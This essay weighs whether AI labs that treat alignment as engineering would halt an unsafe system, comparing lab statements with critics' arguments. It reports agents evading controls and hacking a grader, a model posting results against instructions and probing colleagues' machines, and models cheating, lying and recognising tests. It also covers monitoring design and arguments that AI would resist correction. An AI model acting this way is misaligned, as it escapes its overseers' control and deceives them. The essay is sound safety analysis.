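# Whether AI labs that treat alignment as an engineering problem would stop an unsafe system

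## What the two views claim, and what "stopping" can mean

Alignment, in artificial intelligence, means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. The problem exists because developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI model line by line. They train the model on enormous amounts of text and then on feedback about its answers, which produces a system whose behaviour they can measure but only partly explain. A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives some examples: an AI might act for its user in ways that do unforeseen harm, influence people to do things they otherwise would not, or undermine human control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a rival company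 that makes the Claude models, recounts an actual case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. They sell the models and also employ many of the people who study alignment. So the lab that finds a fault in a model usually also decides how serious the fault is and whether work continues.

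### The engineering stance and the stopping stance

Most people who run these labs take the engineering stance, which treats alignment failures as problems to find and fix while development continues. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described an iterative, empirical method in which researchers try to align highly capable systems, see what works, and refine their techniques.

In its later statement of principles, OpenAI turns this into an argument for releasing models. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case a lab would get one chance, and it should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use.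 It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The same document considers what to do if a model's risks outweigh its benefits. It says "We'll work hard to figure out how to mitigate those risks" so that people can still have the benefits. It lists secure testing, restricted settings, access for trusted users only, and releasing tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. The last option would keep a model from the public, but the list does not include giving up the attempt to build such models. OpenAI concedes that nobody has yet proved that greater machine intelligence can help to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

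A small episode from July 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring for those failures, and then restored limited access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely and critically, calls Amodei's version of this outlook the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes it to mean that skilled and moderately cautious work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he objects that Amodei asserts the rest more than he argues for it.

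The stopping stance holds that nobody should ship or build a system not shown to be safe, even if that ends a product or a company. Its best-known proponent is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment for two decades. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, an essay from November, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that", and that they need a very good reason to carry on.

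Both camps want more alignment research, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Under the engineering stance, a lab continues unless it meets a problem it cannot fix, while under the stopping stance, it may not continue until it has shown that the system is safe. When the evidence is poor, as it usually is for the most capable systems, a lab would continue under the first rule and stop under the second.

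### Four things a lab can stop

The mildest stop is to hold back a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. It still published a 244-page model card (a description of the model and its test results), its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does less about misalignment because the model still exists and the lab's own staff may keep using it. OpenAI's long-task model, for example, failed before any customer had it.

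A lab can also stop a training run. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Other research continued, so Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by days, not weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

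Stopping all work on more capable models goes much further. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) calls this a capability pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. Under his definition, a lab ends all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale research on capabilities, but the company survives and moves people to alignment and its existing products. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 charter, which said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That promise depended on a rival's success and did not cover a discovery by OpenAI that its own systems were unsafe.

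Last, a lab can shut itself down. No frontier lab has done this for safety reasons, so the nearest example is a written provision. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described a structure in which the governing nonprofit could "cancel our equity obligations to shareholders if needed for safety". Cancelling them would have removed one large obstacle to closing the company, though it would not have closed it.

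These stops also differ in whether they are meant to end. A pause is a halt meant to end when some condition is met, while closure permanently ends either a lab's work on more capable models or the lab itself. Pacing, which Amodei has argued for since September 2026, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

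### Three meanings of "alignment cannot be solved"

Critics who say that alignment cannot be solved may mean any of three things, and the right kind of stop depends on which.

They may mean that alignment is impossible in principle, so that no method will ever let people control a mind much more capable than their own, or give it values. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the problem to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. If alignment is impossible in this sense, a pause is the wrong remedy, because the condition for ending it would never be met. Every lab would instead have to permanently stop work on systems above some level of ability. A company could still sell weaker models, so it would not necessarily have to close.

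They may mean that alignment is not solvable in the time available: a method exists, but capabilities will arrive before researchers find it. Lifland holds this position. He thinks that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, and he does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues limit their forecast to current methods and to this decade, which also leaves room for a later solution. The stop that fits this view is a pause on all work on more capable models while alignment research continues, for as long as that research needs.

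Amodei is closer to this second view than the heated debate suggests. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. He also says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. So he and Lifland both think safety research can use more time, but they disagree about how many years it needs and whether a lab must stop to get them.

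The third possible meaning is that alignment cannot be demonstrated even if it is achieved. A lab might build an aligned system and be unable to distinguish it from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic described this problem in 2023. If a model passes very hard tests, including "honeypots" that deliberately tempt it to show misalignment, the lab could be in a very good situation or in one of the worst. Anthropic hoped to tell the two apart through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts. It called even that very difficult, and thought other methods could hardly do it.

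In the third meaning, the stop applies to a particular model. Until someone can check whether the model is safe, the lab should not release it, trust it with important work inside the company, or train a more powerful successor. Lifting the stop requires better evidence, so a new training method without better tests would not be enough. The two stances differ most sharply over this meaning, because an engineer would see a model that has passed every available test as a success, while someone who holds the stopping stance would say that nobody has shown it to be safe.

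### Anthropic's three scenarios of 2023

By March 2023, Anthropic had written down what it would do if alignment proved very hard. Its *Core views on AI safety* treats the difficulty of building safe advanced AI as an open question and divides the possibilities, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios.

1. In the optimistic scenario, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and existing techniques are already largely sufficient. These include training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles. The lab's alignment work then mostly brings the benefits sooner, and it may turn to structural problems such as automation and shifts in power between countries.
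2. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. The lab should identify the risks, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems.
3. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. The lab should gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions can prevent the dangerous systems. In a "near-pessimistic" case, the world might put its effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime.

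Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenario, where it thought safety work could make the most difference. But it warned that signs of the pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the worst cases could look like the best until very powerful systems existed. It therefore concluded that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This places the burden of proof roughly where the stopping stance does.

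The plan has two weaknesses. First, it treats the failure of safety techniques as the key sign that safety is insoluble, but by Anthropic's own account the techniques might appear to work right up to the dangerous point. Second, Anthropic wrote that enough focused work can succeed in the intermediate scenario, but it did not say how likely success must be before a lab builds the next model, or what the lab should do if the work is going well but slowly. A lab that places itself in the intermediate scenario can therefore keep building for a long time without contradicting the document. Anthropic did say that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capabilities only if it could meet safety standards. Later that year these commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the published rules now known as the labs' safety frameworks.

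### "We would stop"

Amodei restated the condition much more briefly in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets after the last reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

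Read literally, the promise applies only if Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. A lab that thought alignment was possible but ten years away would not meet that condition, nor would one whose model passed every test if nobody could really verify that it was safe. Amodei may intend something broader, and his support for pacing suggests that he takes the shortage of time seriously. But he does not say so in that sentence, or specify whether "stop" means halting a training run, all work on more capable models, or the whole company. His other two reasons would also still apply if Anthropic came to believe that safe AI was impossible, because rival states would still be building AI and the hoped-for benefits would still attract customers and investors.

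Other leaders have set different conditions for stopping. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on superintelligence, said in December 2025 that the company would not go on developing a system that "has the potential to run away from us". That pledge depends on the particular system being developed, so it could take effect while everyone at Microsoft still believed that alignment was solvable in general.

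The engineering stance is logically compatible with a promise like Amodei's. A lab can believe that a fix exists, work on it, and sincerely intend to stop if that belief turns out to be false. The difficulty is practical. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, says safe development depends on three things: safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is), and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). The engineering stance is mainly a bet on safety progress. Amodei's promise applies only if that bet fails, and keeping it would then depend on whether the lab recognised that the fix was not coming (risk evaluation) and whether it could still stop (capability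 restraint).

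## Why labs answer a failure with more work

Developers who bet on safety progress follow a routine. They train a model, test it, and look for the cause of any failure they find. Then they change the training or build a safeguard around the model. They release the result to a small group of users, turn the problems that appear into new tests, and widen access as failures become rarer and milder. Software companies work in much the same way, but a programmer can usually find the faulty line and correct it. An alignment researcher can only change what the model learns from, or what surrounds it, and then measure whether its behaviour has improved.

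### One trip round the loop

The long-task model that OpenAI withdrew and then partly restored in 2026 went through all of these steps. OpenAI had built it to work by itself for very long periods, and it was good enough at this to disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But it also behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI explains that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round. On one occasion it posted its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly took the results down, but outsiders had already copied the method into their own work.

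OpenAI found two causes. Its controls checked each action separately, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something nobody would have approved. The model was also worse at remembering its instructions in long sessions. OpenAI trained it to remember them better, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it and alert the user. It also turned the failures into tests, and found that models that improved on them behaved more safely in actual use.

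Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after limited access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention and was tuning the safeguards to interrupt people less often.

This is modest evidence that the repair worked. The replays were few, and the company that wanted its model back also decided which misses were minor. One miss it classed as minor was a failed attempt, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines. Still, the case shows why a lab would rather repair such a model than scrap it. The persistence that led the model to get past its restrictions also let it work on a hard problem for so long, so a lab that gave up on persistent models would lose a useful product.

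### The case for learning from real models

Answering a failure with more work makes sense if nobody gets a complicated system right the first time. OpenAI concluded from its long-task model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." If so, a lab gains little from another six months of internal testing and may learn more from a small, closely watched release.

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, made a similar argument against calls for a pause in 2023. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose argued that alignment research advances through feedback from real systems, and that a pause would cut researchers off from the most informative ones. Later events partly support this. The models of 2025 deceived people and cheated on tests in ways that gave researchers concrete examples to study, and researchers then made real progress against both problems. But critics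 can cite the same history, because the labs had chosen to build the models whose failures researchers learned from.

In November 2026, Amodei argued that AI developers can change the odds of disaster. He wrote that when he entered the field, people sometimes talked as if those odds were fixed, like a roll of dice. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he believes, the risks can become "very small". He thus treats holding a model back as one of the engineer's tools, alongside better training and inspection.

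### Why slowing down belongs to the engineering stance

Amodei's call for pacing follows from the feedback argument, though it can look like a concession to people who want labs to stop. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

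On this reasoning, time is most valuable while models are strong enough to show the dangerous behaviour but too weak to do irreparable harm. Slowing down now would lengthen that period, whereas a year's pause in 2023 would only have delayed it by a year.

The argument is persuasive for laboratory research but less so for everything else. Amodei himself says that slower progress would also give society time to deliberate about how people use the technology. That was also true in 2023, and legislators could have begun deliberating then without a more capable model.

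Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed in 2026. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident then showed him what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

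Both reasons are about capabilities growing faster than researchers can repair faults, and an engineer slows production when that happens. Amodei can believe that a fix exists and still want to slow down, but he must think that the fix will take longer than the current pace allows and that rivals can be brought to slow down too, which is why his plan relies on coordination. So he can argue for slower progress and still call a halt undesirable.

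### Does the problem look solvable from inside a lab?

In 2025, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was "getting pretty nervous". Labs were making much more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and several models trained heavily this way lied or cheated on their tasks. He wrote an internal memo about it, but by January 2026 he thought the memo had not aged well. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) explains why he had become more optimistic than ever.

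His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI puts the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another AI judges its behavior. Claude models improved a great deal on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. The fixes were also simple. In agentic misalignment, a model acting as an agent turns against the people it works for. Some extra training examples, prompts and reward data reduced this to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests.

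Leike concludes, for Anthropic's models only, that recognising audits has some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress. His colleagues found training data that made one model much more likely to notice that it was being tested. After they removed the data, the model noticed less often and was also less misaligned. If it had behaved well only because it knew it was being tested, one would expect it to have become more misaligned.

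Even so, Leike calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. He says researchers now work "on easy mode" because they can still read and understand what their models produce. Under his plan, they need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Such models could then work out how to align their more capable successors, so researchers would not have to tackle the harder problem directly.

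His colleague Evan Hubinger has almost the same view of current models, which he considers pretty well aligned, but is much more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) uses a scale of how hard alignment might be, devised by Chris Olah, another Anthropic researcher. At the easy end, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine. Further up it resembles the Apollo programme, and near the top P versus NP, a famously hard question in theoretical computer science. If researchers only had to train away bad behaviour they could easily detect, alignment would be at the steam-engine level, and Hubinger expects they would succeed. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible because little of the evidence so far rules it out.

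Labs answer a failure with more work because researchers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People can correct a model's bad behavior and check the correction when they can read a record of what it did and see that it is bad, but nobody can reliably do this with a system whose actions are too complex to follow. The misaligned models of 2025 were also easy to catch because their bad intentions appeared in their visible reasoning and researchers could provoke them with invented scenarios.

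Hubinger is most concerned about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. At the beginning of 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%, the highest of the three he considered. His argument goes like this:

1. Such tasks reward a model for gathering resources and influence, because these help with almost any long-term aim.
2. Enough training of this kind is likely to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals of its own.
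3. Most agents of that sort would have a reason to behave well during training, so that training does not change their goals.
4. Training that rewards only results would then no longer correct those goals, because the results would look good.

In late 2025, Hubinger thought that labs had not yet done enough of this training to find out whether he was right. But he had lowered his estimate of the risk that a model becomes misaligned merely by learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%. So he does revise his views in response to evidence, and the evidence he wants is about models that can hide what they are doing.

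Leike and Hubinger both want to use AI for alignment research, but they disagree about how much of the work people can leave to it. Leike expects a gradual transition in which humans can still judge the work because it is in their own field. Hubinger thinks humans must keep working on the hard parts themselves. He argues that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of those parts first, that people who have not worked on them cannot give it useful feedback, and that a race between labs may leave too little time to work on them at the end.

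OpenAI's long-task model appeared half a year after Leike's essay, and it fits both his account and Hubinger's. It failed on long tasks, the area that worried Hubinger, and OpenAI seems to have reduced the failures with fairly ordinary fixes, as Leike would expect. But in at least one case the model had described, in its reasoning and to its user, how it was getting round a control, so by Hubinger's standard this was still the easy version of the problem.

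Hubinger stated his position more plainly after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. He wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Researchers can evidently treat alignment as an engineering problem without believing it is nearly solved.

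### What has to be true for the loop to work

Trial and error works well for aircraft and medicines because engineers and doctors can usually see a failure, survive it, and correct it before the next one. For it to work for AI, failures must be visible, the world must survive them, and researchers must fix them faster than capabilities grow. All three conditions hold to some extent today, but any of them could stop holding.

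A lab can already miss unsafe behaviour by its own models. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards and could reach the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic had found the incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 records, but the search missed some records. Anthropic reports that when staff collected these in August for METR, an independent evaluation group, they found a fourth incident. It dated from January, the month in which Leike published his optimistic assessment. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months, and a model that tried to conceal its actions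 would be harder to catch.

Whether a lab survives a failure depends more on what the model can do than on how well the lab has aligned it. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable model could have been catastrophic. Surviving past failures is therefore no reason for a lab to feel safe, because its next model will be stronger.

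The danger can also build up without any single disaster. Labs use their models to develop the next ones, so a fault may pass from one generation to another. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has warned that misalignment which is rare and survivable today could compound over generations until people lose control. Critics go further and argue that with superintelligence, labs would have only one chance to get alignment right.

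The race between repairs and capabilities is the hardest of the three to judge. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the research blog Windows on Theory, argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. Expected harm depends on both how often a model fails and how much damage each failure does, so falling failure rates could look like success while the danger grows. For example, if failures become half as frequent but three times as damaging, the expected harm rises by half.

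The labs hope to speed up the repairs by giving the work to AI. In one project, Anthropic had Claude train other models, without human direction, to do better on public tests for common alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But researchers have fewer answers for tasks that have no clear score. Leike admits that his teams spent a good part of 2025 on such tasks without much progress, and that alignment research is one of them. He hopes to make progress by separating out the parts that researchers can measure and by having models repeat the most interesting results many times.

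A reader replying to Leike's essay pointed out a weakness in that plan. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, but automated researchers based on one model, or a few similar ones, may all make the same mistake. Repeating an experiment many times would not help if every copy of the model misjudged it the same way.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined its board, also sees a limit to the current fixes. According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their conversation, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects that correcting the ways models cheat for reward and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, but he too hopes that AI systems will find the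 solution during a period of very rapid progress. If so, the labs will need trustworthy AI systems to do this research when they have the least time to check those systems.

### Is good work enough?

Mowshowitz's complaint that Amodei asserts more than he argues is about this gap between doing the work well and succeeding. In his view, Amodei has to believe that good work is enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the most capable models while trying to set a good example. A few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had written that Anthropic is a great company to have if the problems are difficult but within the range of its approaches, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that range.

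He is right that careless builders' ability to make AI more dangerous does not imply that careful builders can make the danger very small. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Amodei that effort matters a great deal, and calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Yet Greenblatt thinks that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, which few engineers in other fields would call very small.

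Amodei came closest to answering this criticism before it was made, in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had accused Anthropic of acting against its own message. Amodei said he was proud of the company's record and pointed to decisions that had served safety and cost the company money, including its strict safeguards against biological weapons. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's sincerity, but Mowshowitz doubts whether even a sincere and competent company would succeed.

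Leike offers a better answer. If he is right, Anthropic only has to show that it can trust its next model with a little more of the research than the last one, and does not have to show today that its methods can align superintelligence. Researchers can test each of these smaller claims, but the three conditions must hold for every successive model, including those whose work people can no longer fully follow.

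### What the stance asks of a lab

A lab that expects to fix its failures must pay people to fix them. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work primarily on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, and announced changes to its containment, monitoring and models. Security engineers mostly make it harder for a misaligned model to do damage, which is different from making the model aligned. The number of staff is also a less reliable measure of the size of the effort than it used to be. In an informal poll that Leike mentions, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

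The lab must also release its models in stages, starting with its own employees. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work as an agent more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour still appeared only later, in monitored internal use. It concludes that labs should rely less on testing before deployment and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to keep a model in use. That is sensible if tests always miss something, but it also means that an undiscovered fault will first appear on the lab's own computers, where the model may be helping to build its successor.

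When a test or an early release goes badly, labs normally delay, as OpenAI did with its long-task model. Under the engineering stance, the delay should last as long as the repair takes. A lab can estimate that time if it understands the fault. Otherwise, it can only set a date to check again. If the fault is still there on that date, the lab can extend the delay, but the process includes no rule for how many extensions should make it doubt that a repair is coming.

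## The case for not shipping, or for closing the labs

People who hold the stopping stance would fix the rule in advance rather than let a lab extend a delay indefinitely, but they disagree about how much the rule should forbid. The weaker version would bar a lab from shipping a system until somebody has shown it to be safe, but would still let the lab build what it likes for its own use. The stronger version would require labs to stop building more capable systems, or to close.

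### Who makes which claim

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, has defended something close to the weaker claim. *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?* recounts his debate with Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy. In it, Tegmark argued that a company should have to show that its system will not teach terrorists to make bioweapons, cannot overthrow the government and will not escape human control.

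Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI want nobody to build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that people can do so without destroying themselves. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central prediction, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

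The ban they want would spare most of today's AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, explains that people could keep their chatbots and self-driving cars, and that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a related point in testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that building an "off-switch" would create the ability to stop AI development, but would not itself shut it all down. Critics sometimes confuse a ban on superintelligence with a ban on all AI. When a public statement called for prohibiting superintelligence, the technology investor Sriram Krishnan described it as a "Stop AI" letter, as Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

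The ban Yudkowsky and Soares call for would have to cover the whole world, so they address governments and expect little from any one company. They write in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* that if OpenAI shut down, another company or nation would destroy the world instead.

Two forum posts ask the labs to close. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* starts from the premise that nobody knows how to build an unstoppably powerful AI that does not kill everyone. It argues that because these companies are working towards AI that powerful, they should shut down, or at least end all capabilities work and do only alignment. It also says their employees should slow the work from inside or quit. The post treats its premise as settled and dismisses the labs' alignment plans in a few sentences, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks those plans might work.

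*A frontier AI company should shut down* makes a more limited proposal, that any one frontier lab close and announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe. The closure would matter mainly as a signal, since politicians would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that declared its own product too dangerous to build. The post concedes that the closure alone would probably not bring about regulation or a joint slowdown. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes at length whether a lab should stop alone, a question that depends largely on what its rivals would do next.

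### The argument that there is only one chance

Bensinger and colleagues accept that trial and error works on today's models, at least on the surface. They expect it to stop working with the first system capable of taking over, because people would then have to solve many problems "on the first critical try".

A weaker model has no real opportunity to seize power, so its behaviour in tests reveals little about what it would do with one. Bensinger and colleagues compare such tests to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while he knows he is being watched, to learn whether he would abuse real power. They also argue that a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal or switching the system off. If developers get the goal wrong, they may not discover the mistake until the system can stop them from fixing it. Yudkowsky had made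 the same point in *AGI Ruin*: "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares aligning a superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers could correct some mistakes on the Viking 1 Mars lander after its launch in the 1970s, but if the system for making corrections failed, nobody could reach the lander to repair it. An AI lab's means of correction are retraining, monitoring and shutdown, and a misaligned system, unlike a lander, would have a motive to interfere with all three.

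The usual objection is that the phrase "critical first try" misleads people about how much researchers can learn from earlier failures. One of Yudkowsky's defenders sums it up in the comments on *Irretrievability*. The objection has some force, since OpenAI learned useful things from its long-task model, and some of them will presumably apply to the next one. How much such lessons help with the first system that people cannot correct depends on how different it is from the last one that they can.

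In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker says he thinks AI will progress gradually. He points out that each new model has needed exponentially more computing power, which he thinks rules out a program that improves itself to world domination within hours. A misaligned AI would instead have to pursue its plan for a long time without other AIs noticing. Gradual progress would give researchers more attempts at alignment, but they would still have a deadline and might run out of attempts before they solve the problem.

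Others doubt that an AI could prevent correction at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can unplug the AI they have now because it constantly depends on them for electricity, hardware and maintenance. That is true of today's systems, provided somebody notices the problem. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and were hacking other companies by July. Gyges blames inattention and wants the law to make companies monitor their systems, as it does with airlines and power plants. Monitoring would help, but much less with a system that tries hard to hide.

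A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven because it rests on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. That seems a fair criticism of a prediction of 90% or more. The one-chance argument is narrower. If a system can prevent its own correction, nobody gets to learn from that failure, whether the chance of such a failure is 90% or 2%.

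The risk that a system could block its own correction supports closing the labs more than it supports not shipping, because the system could do this inside the lab, before anyone decided whether to sell it.

### What a failure would cost

The risk a lab should accept depends on what happens if the lab is wrong. Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit *B*, that the system fails with probability *p*, and that a failure does harm *L*. The expected net benefit of release is *B* − *pL*, which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/*L*.

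Set *B* at 1. If a failure costs 5 and people can recover from it, the release pays as long as the chance of failure is below 20%. If the failure is irrecoverable and costs 1,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. (When a failure also wipes out the benefit, the limit is *B*/(*B* + *L*). That is about 17% for a loss of 5 and still about 0.1% for a loss of 1,000.)

Nobody has measured *L*, so these figures are only illustrations. Two people who agree on the odds of failure can still disagree about whether to release the system. At a 10% chance of failure, someone who puts the loss *L* at 5 should release it, while someone who puts it at 1,000 should consider the risk a hundred times too high.

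Much of the dispute between the two stances is of this kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), class AI with electricity and the internet and reject the view that it resembles a separate species. Electricity has killed many people, but societies responded with fuses and wiring codes and kept the benefits. If AI is like that, *L* is a small multiple of *B*. *Against Doom and Pause AI* similarly argues that AI does not differ in kind from other risky sciences, though it allows that the risk may differ in magnitude and that physical controls work less well because AI has no equivalent of uranium to lock up. MIRI, by contrast, is concerned with a failure that nobody survives.

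Few people would put the harm of human extinction at only five times the benefits of a product. Those who assume a small *L* are thinking of other failures, such as a hacked server or a model that a company has to withdraw, which are the only kinds anyone has seen so far. Their reasoning therefore depends on whether the next failure will be of the same kind.

Some of the people closest to the work put the chance of the worst outcome well above 0.1%. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is greater than 10%. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts it at about 50%, without claiming precision. He wants a pause now because he expects the basic disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course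 (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power (cited in Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Most of them were academics with no company affiliation.

A lab cannot use these numbers directly as *p* for its next model, because they cover the risk from everything all developers might build over many years, and any single release accounts for only part of it. But if one release accounted for a hundredth of Hubinger's 10%, it would reach the 0.1% limit.

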